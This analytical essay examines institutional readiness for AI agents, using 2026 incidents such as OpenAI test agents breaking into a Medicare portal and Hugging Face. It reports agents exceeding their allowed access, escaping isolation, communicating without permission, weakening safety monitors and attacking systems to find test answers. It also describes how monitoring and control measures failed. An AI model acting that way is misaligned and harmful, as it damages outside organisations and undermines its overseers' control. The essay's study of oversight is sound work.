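In a more realistic test, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They posted the comments over several months from November 2024, without telling the forum's users. Some of the accounts used invented life histories, including that of a rape survivor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that no user had raised the possibility that an AI wrote the comments. The forum's moderators banned undisclosed AI content, but they learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The moderators made it public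 in April 2025.

The users do seem to have been naive about AI, but a human could also have invented those life histories on an anonymous forum. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, so recognition did not fail completely. A platform has more evidence than a user reading a single comment, because it can see how an account behaves across the whole site.

### Twelve weeks before anyone told Medicare

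In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal test model to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the model could not find the figure, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took internal files and login credentials. OpenAI says the model took no records about individual patients.

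Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
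| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Nothing in this timeline suggests that Services Australia noticed the intrusion before OpenAI reported it. This failure of recognition doesn't necessarily show naivety toward agents. The portal let outsiders run commands without a password, so a human intruder might have gone unnoticed too.

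OpenAI's models also accessed data at three other Australian agencies that month. The crime statistics bureau in New South Wales had left login details in a public map, and the Victorian health department had left a key publicly accessible. Both were ordinary negligence. At a national health data institute, the agents tried to get around access controls, but the files they downloaded appear to have been public.

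OpenAI's delay was not naivety either, because it knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia. It did not tell the last of the four agencies until 24 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and admits that it should have handled its response better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company conceded to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had botched the matter.

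The strongest sign of naivety is how the warning was sent and handled. OpenAI emailed it to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily review of the inbox and began checking whether the flaw was real. This process is much too slow when a company is reporting that its own software has already broken in, though it is sensible for tips from strangers. The agency apparently had no separate procedure for such company reports. OpenAI also said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, which conflicts with Stanciuc's later report.

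### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

About three weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest company account of the attack. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated without permission and broke into outside systems to look for answers to the test.

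InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents together pursued goals none could have achieved alone. Crawley and Tanaka warn about this kind of group effect.

In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who later led the security response did not know this. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

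The July repair is a good example of a level 2 failure. The security team recognised a problem and fixed the faults it could see. That is usually enough when a program misbehaves by accident, but it failed here because the agents were still pursuing a goal and could look for another route. The team would have had a better chance of realising this if the May observations had reached it, so poor communication inside the company mattered at least as much as inexperience.

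The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion that week with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company closed the route the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in the police. It had also worked out that the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents, though it did not know whose.

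OpenAI also did not know at first who the attackers were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own agents, and it announced this on 21 July.

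Hugging Face was therefore not naive at level 1, and most of its response worked. But it lost some internal data and credentials before it could stop the agents, so if its experience fits the scheme at all, it was outmatched for a few days.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran a model on its own machines and finished in hours rather than days.

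OpenAI's part in the incident was due more to negligence than to inexperience. Its first statement called the incident unprecedented (OpenAI, 2026), which may be true of its scale, but the company already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning and had not run it on these tests. OpenAI now says its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because it is based on the monitoring system OpenAI had in late August, after its engineers had learned what to look for.

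The agents made mistakes about people too. Many already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so they gained nothing by continuing. Other agents judged the attack unethical and refused to take part.

### Too little defence, too few repairs

Company networks depend on fixed defences, such as passwords and restricted access, that have to work when nobody is watching. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested such defences in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). It gave two OpenAI models a hardened, simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without help in every completed run.

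The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test shows that these fixed defences were too weak, at least against an attacker with that access, but it cannot show naivety because there were no staff to notice or misread anything. At Hugging Face, which had defenders, similar attacks succeeded for a few days before the company stopped them.

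Two other results from the institute are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, had never beaten this network, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. Defences that were adequate in spring may therefore no longer be enough by winter. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker could try 100 networks for about $17,000. Even if most attempts failed against active defenders, the attacker could afford to keep trying.

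Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software, but someone then has to repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck critically reviewed the AI company Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. Some of the remaining repairs were probably under way, so the final share should be higher.

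Software maintainers know how to handle a report of a flaw but are short of time, like the journal with too many manuscripts to review, so this gap is not naivety. A large company can add capacity, but a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings cannot. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year.

Despite the backlog, attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) counts more than 100,000 by mid-November, of which attackers exploit about 1.4%. But that share has hardly changed while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too.

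### Do institutions learn from their failures?

Financial regulators learned quickly from the flash crash of May 2010. US stock exchanges already had automatic trading halts, but these applied only when the whole market fell by a set amount, and the fall that day was slightly too small to trigger them. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two US regulators, describes how the price of one futures contract began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in its trading. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved five-minute halts for individual large stocks whose price moved by 10% within five minutes.

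Regulators later replaced these halts with a system of price limits, which triggered nearly 1,300 halts on one morning in August 2015. Some of those seem to have made the affected investments harder to price. Even so, institutions had a working defence against very fast software within weeks of the crash. It helped that everyone had seen prices collapse, and that a halt works without anyone identifying the algorithm responsible. The victim of the Medicare breach couldn't see it, so nothing prompted a similar reform until OpenAI sent its email.

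Training staff has been less effective. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten campaigns of simulated phishing emails over eight months at a Californian hospital system with more than 19,500 employees. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Trained staff fell for the simulated emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The email's content made far more difference, with about 2% of recipients clicking on a request to update a password and 31% on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

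The emails imitated ordinary fraud, so the trial did not test whether staff can learn to deal with AI agents. But if people learn so little from repeated practice with a familiar trick, similar training on an unfamiliar one will probably do little better. A mistake also had almost no consequences for the employee, whereas the bilbies that survived better after release had lived with real cats. The hospital would probably gain more from measures that still work after someone clicks, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

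OpenAI has changed its procedures since July and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the intrusion lasted for days, but it may be too slow for a more capable model. OpenAI says it wants severe alerts to eventually shut models down automatically.

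OpenAI has also published reports of its agents' misbehaviour, which lets other institutions learn from attacks they did not suffer. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June. But on 20 October, ABC News reported two recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had weakened its safety monitoring. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for them. Its reforms may have reduced such behaviour but had not ended it.

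These published cases are a selected sample. OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search billions of old training and test runs. As late as 28 July, it said its review had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. A company that never searches will have little to report, so a long list of incidents may reflect a company's honesty as much as the danger of its agents.

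The sample also leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed, which makes institutions look better than they are, and attempts that ordinary defences stopped, which makes them look worse. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Outside investigators can correct parts of a company's own account, but they have had little time to do so. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and InfoQ reports that they spent six days at OpenAI.

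Governments are starting to require more disclosure. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks. Mandatory reporting would address the long delay over Medicare, but only for breaches that a company has found.

In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline helps put into effect a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors could catch negligence of the kind OpenAI showed in July by checking whether a company's monitors are running on its riskiest tests. They will find it harder to check for failures that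 nobody has seen before. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors must be hired.
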